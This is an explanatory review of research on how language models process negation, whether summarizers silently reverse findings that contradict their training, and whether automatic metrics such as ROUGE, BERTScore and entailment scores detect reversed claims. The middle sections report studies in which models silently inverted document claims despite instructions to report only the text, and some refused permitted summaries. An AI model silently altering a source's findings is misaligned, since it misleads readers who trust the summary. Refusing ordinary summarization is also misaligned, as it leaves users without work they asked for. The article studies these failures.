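Language models nearly always detect the word "not", but their output often doesn't reflect it. In a 2026 test, models asked for something that is *not* the answer to a question gave the answer anyway in 37% to 71% of cases. Summarizers must fail less often than that, because reviewers find far fewer errors in AI-written notes than such a rate would produce. Copying a negated phrase into a summary doesn't require working out what it implies, so the risk is probably greatest when the model rewords the phrase.

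### Early tests

Researchers first tested negation on BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks in sentences. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Kassner and Schütze's 2020 argument that training on raw text doesn't teach negation well enough. Later studies found that some of these models respond to negation when they have enough context.

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested larger models that write text word by word. Given "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", a model should not continue with "painkiller" or "drug". In the GPT-Neo family, the larger models made such mistakes more often than the smallest one, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text. The GPT-Neo models did no better than chance at telling synonyms from antonyms. Only models further trained to follow instructions beat chance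 at reasoning with negation.

*This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, with 381,300 sentences, about two-thirds of them negated. Templates produce sets such as "Bills are commonly part of birds", "Bills are never part of birds" and the same two sentences about human bodies. A model labels each sentence true or false. On a sample, two native English speakers agreed with the answer key about 90% of the time.

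Several models scored well on some types of sentences only because they gave nearly everything the same label. LLaMA 65B apparently labeled almost every sentence true. Flan-T5-XXL, the most accurate model at 66%, did well on affirmative sentences but seems to have treated negation as a sign of falsehood. It correctly labeled 96% of the negated sentences built from real relations, like the one about birds, but only 6% of those built from false ones, like the one about human bodies. Training on the negated sentences raised scores, but the models still generalized poorly.

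*A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023) reports that models could easily recognize or write simple sentences with "not" but often struggled with more complex structures.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Kim, Koo and Lim point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that a model may answer a negated question wrongly because it mishandles the negation or because it doesn't know the fact. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes by counting only the questions that a model first answers correctly without the negation.

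They took questions about facts, logical relations and images from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to make 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any other city would be a reasonable answer to the second question. The models saw the two questions separately, and the table shows how often a model gave the same answer to both.

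| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

Larger Gemma models repeated their answers less often, the opposite of what Truong and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases.

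GPT-5.6 Luna graded all the answers, including its own. On a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 100 of 102 decisions about repetition, so grading errors probably explain little of the result.

When a question was negated, the open models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied. They also tended to give a default answer to negated questions. A model that defaults to Paris will do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain and badly when asked what is not the capital of France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when the original answer was not its default, and in 34% when it was.

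Some of the repetition may be a reasonable response to an odd question. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a listener might take "not" for a slip and say "Madrid". This could also explain the link with confidence, since a slip is easier to suspect when the answer is obvious. Yoon and colleagues had people check the questions and grading but not answer the questions, so there is no human rate for comparison.

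### What happens inside the model

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Many layers update these lists in turn. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and units called neurons adjust each token's numbers. The start of the answer depends on the numbers at the last token of the prompt.

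Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using cases where the negation had worked. They swapped internal values between the runs with and without "not" to see how the preferred answer changed. Most of the effect is indirect and begins in early layers, where "not" changes the internal values at tokens that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, attention heads carry the change from these and other tokens to the last one.

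The change at the last token, which Yoon and colleagues call the negation signal, is similar whatever the question. It sets off three changes in later layers but doesn't itself specify a new answer. Some attention heads draw less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others draw more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A small set of neurons then promotes particular cities, such as Paris.

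Removing the negation signal from Gemma 3 12B restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Evidence from the other models is mixed. In a comparison at one chosen layer per model, removal raised the share of original answers from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B, but made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B.

A second experiment left the signal in place and reset the parts of the model that respond to it. Resetting five attention heads and 256 neurons in Gemma 3 12B to their values from the question without "not" restored the original answer in 56% of cases. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen parts had little effect on the model's preference.

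When the model wrongly repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In cases where the model changed its answer, one attention head in Gemma 3 12B gave 36% of its attention to tokens like "Spain" in the original question and 9% in the negated one. In cases where the model repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38% to 17%.

Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failed cases. They blocked what five attention heads drew from tokens like "Spain" and doubled the changes in the 256 neurons, which reduced repetition from 100% to 58%. Weak suppression is therefore part of the cause, but more than half of the failures remained.

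It's less clear why confident answers are harder to suppress. Yoon and colleagues suggest that suppression is too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. But when they measured the support that selected attention heads drew from tokens like "Spain", they did not find it stronger in the failed cases for any of the four models.

In this account, the model handles negation differently from how people are thought to. Studies suggest that people first retrieve the meaning without the negation, then use it to work out what to exclude. The model's neurons promote much the same candidates whichever answer the negation rules out, so the model has trouble when the answer ruled out is one they strongly promote.

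Zhou and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation, which is that negation moves a model's preference in the right direction but not always far enough. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the negation, and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, when guessing would give 50%. Yet adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs.

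Zhou and colleagues think the main obstacle is attention in the later layers, which promotes familiar associations such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling that attention from the best layer onward raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. Yoon and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the negation process itself being too weak. Both could be right, since a weak negation process is easier to override.

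In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana report that, within a family of models, accuracy was more closely associated with a model's attention to negation words than with its size.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

A model can give very different answers to two wordings of the same negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short yes-or-no problems about words like "probably" and "might". For example, a prompt might state that someone must be at a party and ask whether it is incorrect that the person will probably be there (the right answer is "no").

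Accuracy averaged 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

The second wording has another common meaning, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. "Is it not correct that she will probably be there?" can invite agreement, like "Isn't it correct?", and then the natural reply is "yes". Guessing would score about 50%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 17.5% suggests that it usually took the question in this sense. The word "not" didn't always cause such a large drop. Accuracy was 56.5% for "Is it not probable that...?" but 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?".

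The test is therefore better evidence about how models handle ambiguous questions than about how they handle negated statements. "The drug was not effective" doesn't prompt agreement in the same way, so a summarizer should be less likely to treat it differently from "the drug was ineffective". Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that allowed this, which may have lowered the scores.

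### Following a stated rule

The strongest models do very well when the prompt defines what "not" means. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested this using artificial rule sets and four conventions for interpreting "not". The conventions can disagree when the rules go in a circle. Suppose *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. No combination of true and false satisfies all three rules. The answer to "Is *b* true?" is then "yes" under one convention, "no" under another and "cannot be determined" under a third. Under the fourth, the search for an answer never ends.

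The main test used 120 sets of rules and told the models which convention to apply. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. The older o4-mini scored at least 98% on three of the conventions but 81% on the one that allows "cannot be determined", mostly because it answered "false" when the answer was undetermined. This resembles the null errors on MedEvidence, where models reported an uncertain effect as no difference.

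Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention. Reordering the rules changed their answers in more than half of the question groups, but almost never changed the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Sonnet 5 was tested both here and by Yoon and colleagues, where it repeated the answer it should have avoided about 40% of the time. The results probably differ because Bao and colleagues spelled out how to treat "not" and gave every question one correct answer, while a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers and no obvious purpose. But Bao and colleagues' rule sets were artificial and all about the same size, so a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee good results on the negations in a medical paper.

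### Do these failures carry over to summaries?

No published study appears to have measured whether models that do badly on negation tests also reverse more statements in their summaries. *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* calls negation considerably underexplored in research on hallucination. The four tasks it studies include completing false premises and answering multiple-choice questions, but not summarization.

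Answering a negated question and summarizing a negated finding require nearly opposite behavior. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to avoid writing "Madrid". To summarize "the patient has no chest pain", it has to write "chest pain" and keep the "no". Repeating the negated item, which Yoon and colleagues count as a failure, is part of a correct summary. The suppression they describe isn't needed for summarization and could even interfere with it.

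Error rates in clinical notes are also evidence against a simple carryover from the capital-of-Spain test. Suppose only one in ten sentences in GPT-4's notes contained a negation, which is probably too low for medical notes. Even if every hallucination that Asgari and colleagues found (in about 1.5% of sentences) were a mishandled negation, the failure rate for negated sentences would be about 15%, far below the rates in the capital-of-Spain test, although that test used different models. Most of the hallucinations were of other kinds, so the true rate is likely much lower.

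Models also seem to handle negation better in a prompt than in their training data. *Negation Neglect* describes training the open model Qwen3.5-397B on documents that present a made-up claim, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint, and repeatedly warn that it is false. After training, the model treated such claims as true 88.6% of the time, up from 2.5%, and almost as often as after training on documents without the warnings. But models given the same documents in the prompt recognized that the claims were false. The second result is the relevant one for summarizers, because they work from a document in the prompt.

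Models can still make errors when the text is in the prompt. One benchmark Yoon and colleagues used asks about invented people and supplies documents about them, so a model can't rely on memorized facts. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the original answer in 68% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 65%, more than on questions about well-known facts. According to *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), models are also less consistent at telling faithful statements from hallucinations when the text is negated, which matters for automatic checks of summaries.

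The most direct evidence about summaries is old. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that most errors by summarizers of the time involved names, numbers and pronouns, and that negation errors were less common. In *Dr. Summarize* (2020), a study of programs that summarize doctor-patient conversations, adding components designed to handle negation raised the program's F1 score for negation from 70.1 to 81.5. Better handling of negation can therefore improve summaries, but the program was built for one task and was much simpler than current language models.

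### Where rewording makes negation harder

A summarizer has to work out what "did not reduce deaths" implies if it replaces the phrase, simplifies it or joins it to another, but not if it copies the phrase unchanged. The examples below are invented.

| Source | Faulty summary | What changed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial could not rule out harm. | The trial ruled out harm. | Half of a double negative disappeared | Reversal |
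| No fever or cough. Has a rash. | No fever, cough or rash. | Two sentences became one | Reversal |
| Pain scores did not rise or fall. | Pain scores fell. | The summary kept one direction and lost the "not" | Null error |
| Not all patients responded. | No patients responded. | "Not all" became "no" | Exaggeration |
| No patient had a stroke. | No patient had a serious complication. | A general term replaced a specific one | Overgeneralization |

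Replacing a negated phrase with an antonym is safe only when there are two possibilities. "Not alive" means "dead", but "did not rise" doesn't mean "fell", because the quantity may have stayed the same. Similarly, Truong and colleagues point out that "not unattractive" doesn't imply "attractive".

In a study of model internals, Zhou and colleagues found that models handle "not" partly by suppressing the negated idea, but mainly by building a positive idea to replace it, so that "not gas" promotes "liquid" and "solid". This works well for states of matter, but a summarizer that did the same with "did not increase" might write "decreased" and turn a null result into an effect. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in summaries.

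Merging sentences is risky because the model has to preserve which words a negation covers. *Dr. Summarize* gives a real example. A patient had been taking isotretinoin for acne, had stopped five months earlier, and was taking nothing for bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. One version of the paper's summarization program wrote that the patient was "not on" the acne drug but "off of bradycardia for last 5 months", attaching the stopping date to the heart condition instead of the drug. Another version stayed close to the patient's own words and got the acne drug's history right.

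Conversations add another difficulty because the note has to combine the doctor's question with the patient's answer. *Dr. Summarize* found that programs without special handling of negation did worse when a patient answered "nope" and then added something affirmative, such as "fine".

A less obvious problem arises when summaries replace a specific word with a broader one, as they often do. An affirmative sentence usually remains true after this change, but a negated one may not. As Truong and colleagues explain, a man who owns a dog owns an animal, but a man who doesn't own a dog may still own a cat. Similarly, "two patients had a stroke" supports "two patients had a serious complication", but "no patient had a stroke" doesn't support "no patient had a serious complication", because patients may have had other complications.

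Summaries that reword more should therefore contain more negation errors than those that stay close to the source. GPT-4's negation errors were concentrated in the plan section of the note, which is at least consistent with this, since a model often has to assemble the plan from remarks scattered through the consultation. A stronger test would have the same models summarize the same negated findings twice, once with the original wording allowed and once in plain language.

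## Do models reverse findings that contradict what they believe?

Some models reverse plainly false claims in artificial documents without saying so. The share reversed ranges from almost none to nearly half, depending on the model, the topic and the training. In tests based on real medical trials, however, models followed the text closely even after researchers had altered it. No published study appears to have checked whether summaries of real papers reverse unexpected findings more often than expected ones.

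### When the source and the training disagree

A model that summarizes a document draws on both the text in the prompt and what it learned in training. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions between passages in the prompt and from inconsistencies within what the model has learned. In this section, a model "believes" a claim if it would normally present the claim as true without being given a document.

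When a source contradicts what a model learned in training, the summary should report what the source says, because the source may be right. A trial that overturns standard practice contradicts most of what the model has read on the subject, and a summary that reports the old view instead omits the finding that made the trial important. If there is reason to doubt the finding, the model can add a separate note. When asked for advice, such as whether to drink bleach, a model should rely on what it learned in training.

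Research on question answering gives mixed results on whether models follow a passage that contradicts what they have learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the different results of two earlier studies to the quality of the evidence. In the first, researchers replaced a name in a passage with another name, and models kept the answer they had learned 47% of the time. In the second, the false passages were fluent and coherent, and models followed them 96% of the time.

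*Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reports that models readily accept a text when it is the only evidence, but lean toward what they learned in training when the prompt contains evidence on both sides. This could matter for scientific papers, because a paper with a surprising result usually describes the earlier studies it contradicts. According to *Task Matters* (2025), the less plausible a text is, the more models fall back on what they learned in training.

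### One document, two claims

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, directly tested how models summarize claims that contradict what they believe. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, averaging 264 words, that each present a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The documents in a pair differ only in the central claim. One might report that the Earth orbits the Sun, which models accept, and the other that the Sun orbits the Earth, which they reject.

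The researchers asked 22 model checkpoints (versions saved at particular stages of training) to summarize each document in one sentence. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and 19 checkpoints of smaller open models. An LLM judge then sorted the summaries into eight types, which the table illustrates with invented summaries of the document about the Sun.

| Response | Example | Counted as faithful |
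|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial labeling | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
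| Reframing | This satirical text imagines a Sun that orbits the Earth. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

The main measure is how much more often a model faithfully reports claims it accepts than claims it rejects. This gap was positive for all 22 checkpoints, ranging from 3.8 percentage points for a small version of the open model Tulu-3 to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude faithfully reported 99.0% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of those it rejected. Every checkpoint faithfully reported at least 94% of the claims it accepted, so a general inability to summarize doesn't explain the gap.

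The gap counts hedges and refusals the same as reversals, so it isn't a reversal rate. It also penalizes some good summaries, because the judge's instructions treat "according to the document" as hedging, even though attributing a doubtful claim to its source is often right.

Only a silent inversion leaves the reader believing the opposite of what the document claims, with no warning. In one case, a document falsely claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. The prompt told GPT-4o to report only what the document stated, but the model wrote that the study had found consistent evidence refuting the claim.

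### How training changes the response

After a model has learned from raw text, developers usually train it further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favor the kind of answer that graders preferred when comparing pairs.

Silent inversions became far more common after preference training in a test on 386 documents about sensitive topics (false health and science claims, and stereotypes about groups of people). Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of the rejected claims after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% after preference training. Its share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%.

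Hedging in this model rose slightly after preference training, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues say that such training removes the hedges and disclaimers that would have alerted the reader. Silent inversion was already more common than hedging before preference training, and the new inversions mostly replaced faithful summaries.

The 46.9% figure also depends on the prompt, which began with "You are a helpful assistant." Without that sentence, the same model silently inverted 27.2% of the claims and more often labeled them as false. The rate of silent inversion still rose about sevenfold between stages, from 3.9% to 27.2%.

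Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the same documents and silently inverted the findings of 1.3%, while GPT-4o refused 1.3% and silently inverted 14.5%. Claude and Tulu-3 70B had similarly low rates of faithful summaries (42% and 36%), but a reader who gets a refusal knows to open the document.

Claude's refusals are also weak evidence of how it handles medical papers. It faithfully reported 88% of the false health and science claims, so at least 167 of its roughly 180 refusals must have been about stereotypes.

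To test whether safety training causes the gap, the researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without the safety examples. Removing these examples reduced the gap on sensitive topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points after preference training. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver, but about four-fifths of the gap remained without it. On facts and mathematics, removing the examples widened the gap from 20.8 to 25.0 points, so safety training can't explain the problem there.

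Larger models often had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version, perhaps because a larger model recognizes more false claims. But size alone doesn't explain the gap. After supervised fine-tuning only, Tulu-3 70B had a smaller gap than Tulu-3 8B, and DeepSeek-V3, far larger than either Llama model, had a gap of 15.8 points.

Asking models to reason step by step before summarizing widened the gap for several of them, including Llama 3.1 70B, whose gap reached 40.7 points, but it also made silent inversions rarer. These fell from 8.2% to 4.5% of all rejected claims for GPT-4o and from 23.9% to 11.1% for the preference-trained Tulu-3 70B. Claude's faithful summaries fell to 10.3%, largely because it began to describe the documents as fabricated or satirical.

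### False facts and wrong mathematics

The 52 documents with false facts and the 196 with wrong mathematics are the closest to quantitative reports. Neither group involves sensitive topics, so a model has no safety reason to change the claims. The table shows how often six of the models faithfully reported claims they reject.

| Model | False facts | Wrong mathematics | False health and science claims | Stereotypes | Contested claims |
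|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 64% | 88% | 25% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 87% | 77% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 87% | 64% | 59% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 78% | 77% | 83% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 91% |
| Tulu-3 70B (final version) | 56% | 82% | 44% | 31% | 94% |

Claude had the lowest mathematics score in the table, but about 70% of its summaries counted as unfaithful on facts and mathematics together reported the claim and then corrected it. These made up 23.4% of all its summaries in the two categories.

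Most models silently inverted claims about facts and mathematics less often than claims about sensitive topics, but Claude did so more often. Without the "helpful assistant" instruction, silent inversions made up 8.5% of DeepSeek-V3's summaries of factual and mathematical claims, 7.7% of GPT-4o's and 4.4% of Claude's.

Many of these cases change a number rather than the direction of an effect. One document gives the integral of *x*² from 1 to 4 as 5, when the correct value is 21. Under the judge's instructions, a summary that silently replaces 5 with 21 counts as a silent inversion. A model that silently corrected an arithmetic error in a financial report would hide the error from anyone using the summary to check the report.

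Preference training may encourage models to silently correct false facts in particular. Zahraei and colleagues gave pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers to Tulu-3's reward model, a program trained to predict which answers graders prefer. It scored the faithful answer higher in about 93% of pairs on mathematics but only 23% of pairs on false facts. Tulu-3 8B changed in a similar way between supervised fine-tuning and the final version. Its rate of faithfully reporting false facts fell from 94% to 67%, while its rate for wrong mathematics fell only from 88% to 86%. The similarity is suggestive, although Tulu-3's preference training method doesn't rely on a reward model.

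The contested claims are perhaps the most relevant to research papers. One of them, that immigration reduces the wages of native-born workers, is about the direction of an effect. All 22 checkpoints reported at least 86% of the contested claims faithfully, and the rates for the two versions never differed by more than about 5 points. Models therefore seem to override a document when it contradicts something they treat as settled, and most surprising research findings are much less extreme than the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

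### From templates to real text

Unlike real papers, the documents in the experiment contain formally worded conclusions with little evidence for them. One summary includes the correct remark that its document "provides no specific data". A real trial report contains methods and results that support its conclusion, which may make a model less likely to override it. The experiment also sorted claims into accepted and rejected the same way for every model, although a small model may not be able to detect that a particular integral is wrong.

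The judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, appears reliable on this material. It chose the same type as the majority of five human annotators for 99 of 100 summaries. But all 100 summaries came from one model, and what an LLM judge has learned can also bias its choices.

A second test used 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Seven models summarized each post with and without step-by-step reasoning, and only two of the 4,592 responses were silent inversions. GPT-4o inverted none of the posts, though it had silently inverted about 15% of the claims on sensitive topics in the artificial documents.

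The judge still rated 37% to 46% of the summaries without reasoning as unfaithful, mostly for hedging. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that claims in informal posts are less forceful, so models soften them instead of inverting them. Some of the hedging may be good summarizing, since "the poster claims" is a natural way to describe a forum post. The posts had no matching versions with true claims, so it's unclear how much the models would have hedged on those.

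Research papers are as formal as the templates but contain far more evidence than either the templates or the posts, which averaged 38 words. So neither the 46.9% nor the two in 4,592 is a reasonable estimate for papers.

### Are surprising results at greater risk?

If learned beliefs cause reversals, the reversals should cluster on surprising findings. Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 findings, of which 50 are surprising, and reverses 10% of the surprising ones and 0.2% of the rest. It will reverse about seven findings, five of them surprising. The overall error rate is only 0.7%, but one surprising finding in ten now appears to confirm the accepted view. These errors would also be systematic, making the evidence look more settled than it is.

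Models have expectations about the direction of effects. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to predict the results of published economics and finance studies from a description of the setting, the cause and the outcome measured. The best models were right about 84% of the time, though they may have remembered some of the papers. Across *EconCausal*'s tasks, models averaged 78% accuracy on positive effects, 64% on negative effects and 19% on results with no significant effect.

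The last figure suggests that models are least likely to predict null results. If expectations distort summaries, null errors, in which the summary reports an effect the study didn't find, may be more common than reversals. The benchmark can't confirm this because it had models predict results they hadn't seen rather than summarize them.

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* reports the closest test on real papers, and the result is reassuring. Researchers reversed the statement of the primary outcome in abstracts of cancer trials and had three commercial models classify the trials. The models followed the altered text, with accuracy between 96% and 99% when scored against the reversed results, about the same as on the original abstracts.

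The researchers then added each paper's real DOI, a permanent identifier that a model might associate with the true result. This modestly lowered the scores of the Gemini and Claude models but barely affected GPT-5.2, so remembering a paper can interfere slightly with reading it. The task was easier than summarization, since the models only had to classify the trial, and many of the reversed results would not have been surprising.

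In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions and the trial reports needed to answer them, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models then judged whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the replacement.

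The models answered largely as they had with the real treatments. Without the trial reports, they were more likely to call the effect uncertain, so they could recognize to some extent that the treatments were implausible, but they relied on the reports when they had them. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, replacing the treatment raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

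These results seem to conflict with those of Zahraei and colleagues, but the two tests differ in whether the model has a familiar alternative to the claim it is given. A model that rejects "the Sun orbits the Earth" can substitute the familiar opposite. Its training data probably included nothing about whether bowling balls lower blood pressure, so it has no competing result to report. A trial that contradicts an established treatment is more like the Sun example, because the model could report the established view instead. But the trial also comes with detailed results, which the models followed closely in both medical tests.

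A direct test would compare how often models reverse surprising and expected findings when summarizing real papers. Famous surprising findings would be poor test cases, because a model has probably learned them and they no longer contradict what it believes. Reversals should be most likely for surprising results published after a model's training ended, because the model has learned only the older view.

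## Do automatic metrics notice when a claim has been reversed?

Many older metrics miss reversed claims. Scores based on shared words barely change when a single word reverses a claim, and in a 2021 test, six specialized metrics missed most antonym swaps in news summaries. LLM judges do much better when they are given the source. But recent tests mostly pool reversals with other errors, so it is unclear how often the judges catch reversals alone.

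### Two requirements

Companies and researchers use automatic metrics to compare models and filter out bad summaries, because people can check only a small share of them. A metric that is meant to catch reversals has to meet two requirements. Its score must fall when an edit reverses the meaning, and it must stay about the same when an edit changes only the wording. Negation makes it hard to meet both. Suppose the source reports that most patients survived:

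| Summary | Agrees with the source? | Contains "not"? |
|---|---|---|
| Most patients survived. | Yes | No |
| Most patients did not survive. | No | Yes |
| Most patients died. | No | No |
| Most patients did not die. | Yes | Yes |

A metric that marks down any summary with an extra "not" would correctly lower the score of the second summary. But it would also lower the score of the fourth, which is accurate, and miss the error in the third. If researchers tested this metric only by inserting "not" into correct summaries, it would catch every error in the test.

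Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a summary in a known way and compare its scores before and after.

### Word overlap

ROUGE, the traditional score for summaries, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, usually a summary that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Here is an invented reference of 20 words, all different:

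"Among 400 adults leaving hospital, the new drug reduced relapse over two years compared with placebo, according to a trial."

If a summary copies this sentence but changes "reduced" to "increased", 19 of the 20 words still match, so ROUGE-1 is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. The change breaks two of the sentence's 19 pairs of neighboring words, "drug reduced" and "reduced relapse", so ROUGE-2 is 17 ÷ 19, or about 0.89. The table compares this summary with two others of the same length.

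| Summary | Finding | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 400 adults leaving hospital, the new drug increased relapse over two years compared with placebo, according to a trial. | Reversed | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Among 400 adults leaving hospital, placebo reduced relapse over two years compared with the new drug, according to a trial. | Reversed | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| A trial of 400 adults leaving hospital found fewer relapses over two years on the new drug than on placebo. | Correct | 0.65 | 0.42 |

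The second summary swaps the drug and the placebo but contains exactly the same words as the reference, so it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. The third summary is accurate but scores far lower than either reversal because its wording is different. ROUGE therefore fails both requirements. The penalty for a reversed claim is even smaller in longer summaries, where one wrong word in 200 lowers ROUGE-1 by only 0.005.

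Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) found in *GO FIGURE* that an error can even raise a summary's score. They took 500 reference summaries from each of three collections, two of news and one of chat conversations, and inserted up to three errors in each summary. Some errors were wrong names or pronouns, while others negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its antonym. In the one-sentence summaries of BBC news, the negations and antonyms raised the average ROUGE-1 score from 10.61 to 10.92 out of 100.

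The scores are low because the researchers compared each summary with the whole article instead of a reference summary. That may also explain why the scores rose, since negating a verb usually adds words such as "did" and "not", which a long article probably contains. In the chat summaries, the same edits lowered ROUGE-1 by about one point.

Gabriel and colleagues also give an example of a reversed direction. One summary reported that Scotland's renewable energy output had increased by 45%, and changing "increased" to "decreased" had no effect on ROUGE-L. This can happen if the article describes the rise in other words, because then neither verb matches a word in the article.

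ROUGE is a fixed formula, so these weaknesses remain no matter how good the model that wrote the summary is.

### Embedding similarity

BERTScore gives partial credit for similar words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the word's context. The metric matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. An accurate rewording should therefore lose fewer points than it does with ROUGE. But "increased" and "decreased" appear in nearly the same contexts, so their embeddings tend to be similar, and the other words in a reversed sentence still have close matches.

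In the *GO FIGURE* tests, BERTScore fell only slightly as the number of errors grew. On the BBC summaries, it averaged 83.76 for the originals and 80.08 for randomly chosen summaries, so the useful range was less than four points. At the lowest level of editing, negations and antonyms reduced the average to 83.56. Only about half of the summaries contained an inserted error at that level, so the drop was roughly 0.4 points per altered summary, or a ninth of the range. Ordinary differences in wording between two correct summaries could easily change the score by more.

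*FactSim* (2026) gives a small example in which ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both scored pairs of sentences with different meanings as more similar than pairs with the same meaning. It attributes this to negation and sentence structure.

### Question answering

Another group of metrics uses question answering to compare the summary with the source. A program generates questions from one of the two texts, a model answers them from each text, and the score depends on how well the answers match.

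A metric that generates questions from a summary, then compares the answers obtained from the summary and the source, can catch a reversal only if an answer depends on the direction. From the false summary sentence "The drug increased relapse", the program might generate the question "What did the drug increase?" The answer from the summary is "relapse". If the answering model doesn't detect the false premise, it will also answer "relapse" from the source, and the two answers will match. A question such as "Did relapse rise or fall?" would expose the error, but many of these programs build their questions around names and noun phrases.

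The *GO FIGURE* results fit this explanation. FEQA, which generates questions from the summary, averaged 27.87 on the original BBC summaries. At the highest level of editing, wrong names and pronouns reduced it to 15.81, while negations and antonyms reduced it only to 26.06. After allowing for the number of errors inserted, a wrong name or pronoun lowered the score about five times as much as a negation or antonym.

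### Entailment models

Entailment metrics test the relevant property, whether the source supports the summary. SummaC, a widely used one, scores how well each source sentence supports each summary sentence. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, then combines these scores. The simplest version averages them. A reversed sentence should get little support from the passage it misreports.

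However, either averaging scores or keeping only the highest can hide a reversal. Averaging dilutes it, as with the contradiction score that Williams used on trial summaries. Keeping only the highest score can let a false claim pass because one sentence in the source supports it. For example, a paper reporting that a drug reduced relapse may also mention an earlier study in which relapse increased, and that sentence would support the reversed summary.

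Entailment models can also misjudge correct answers. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) describes correct answers that received low entailment or high contradiction scores because their wording or use of negation differed from the expected answer.

### Trained checkers

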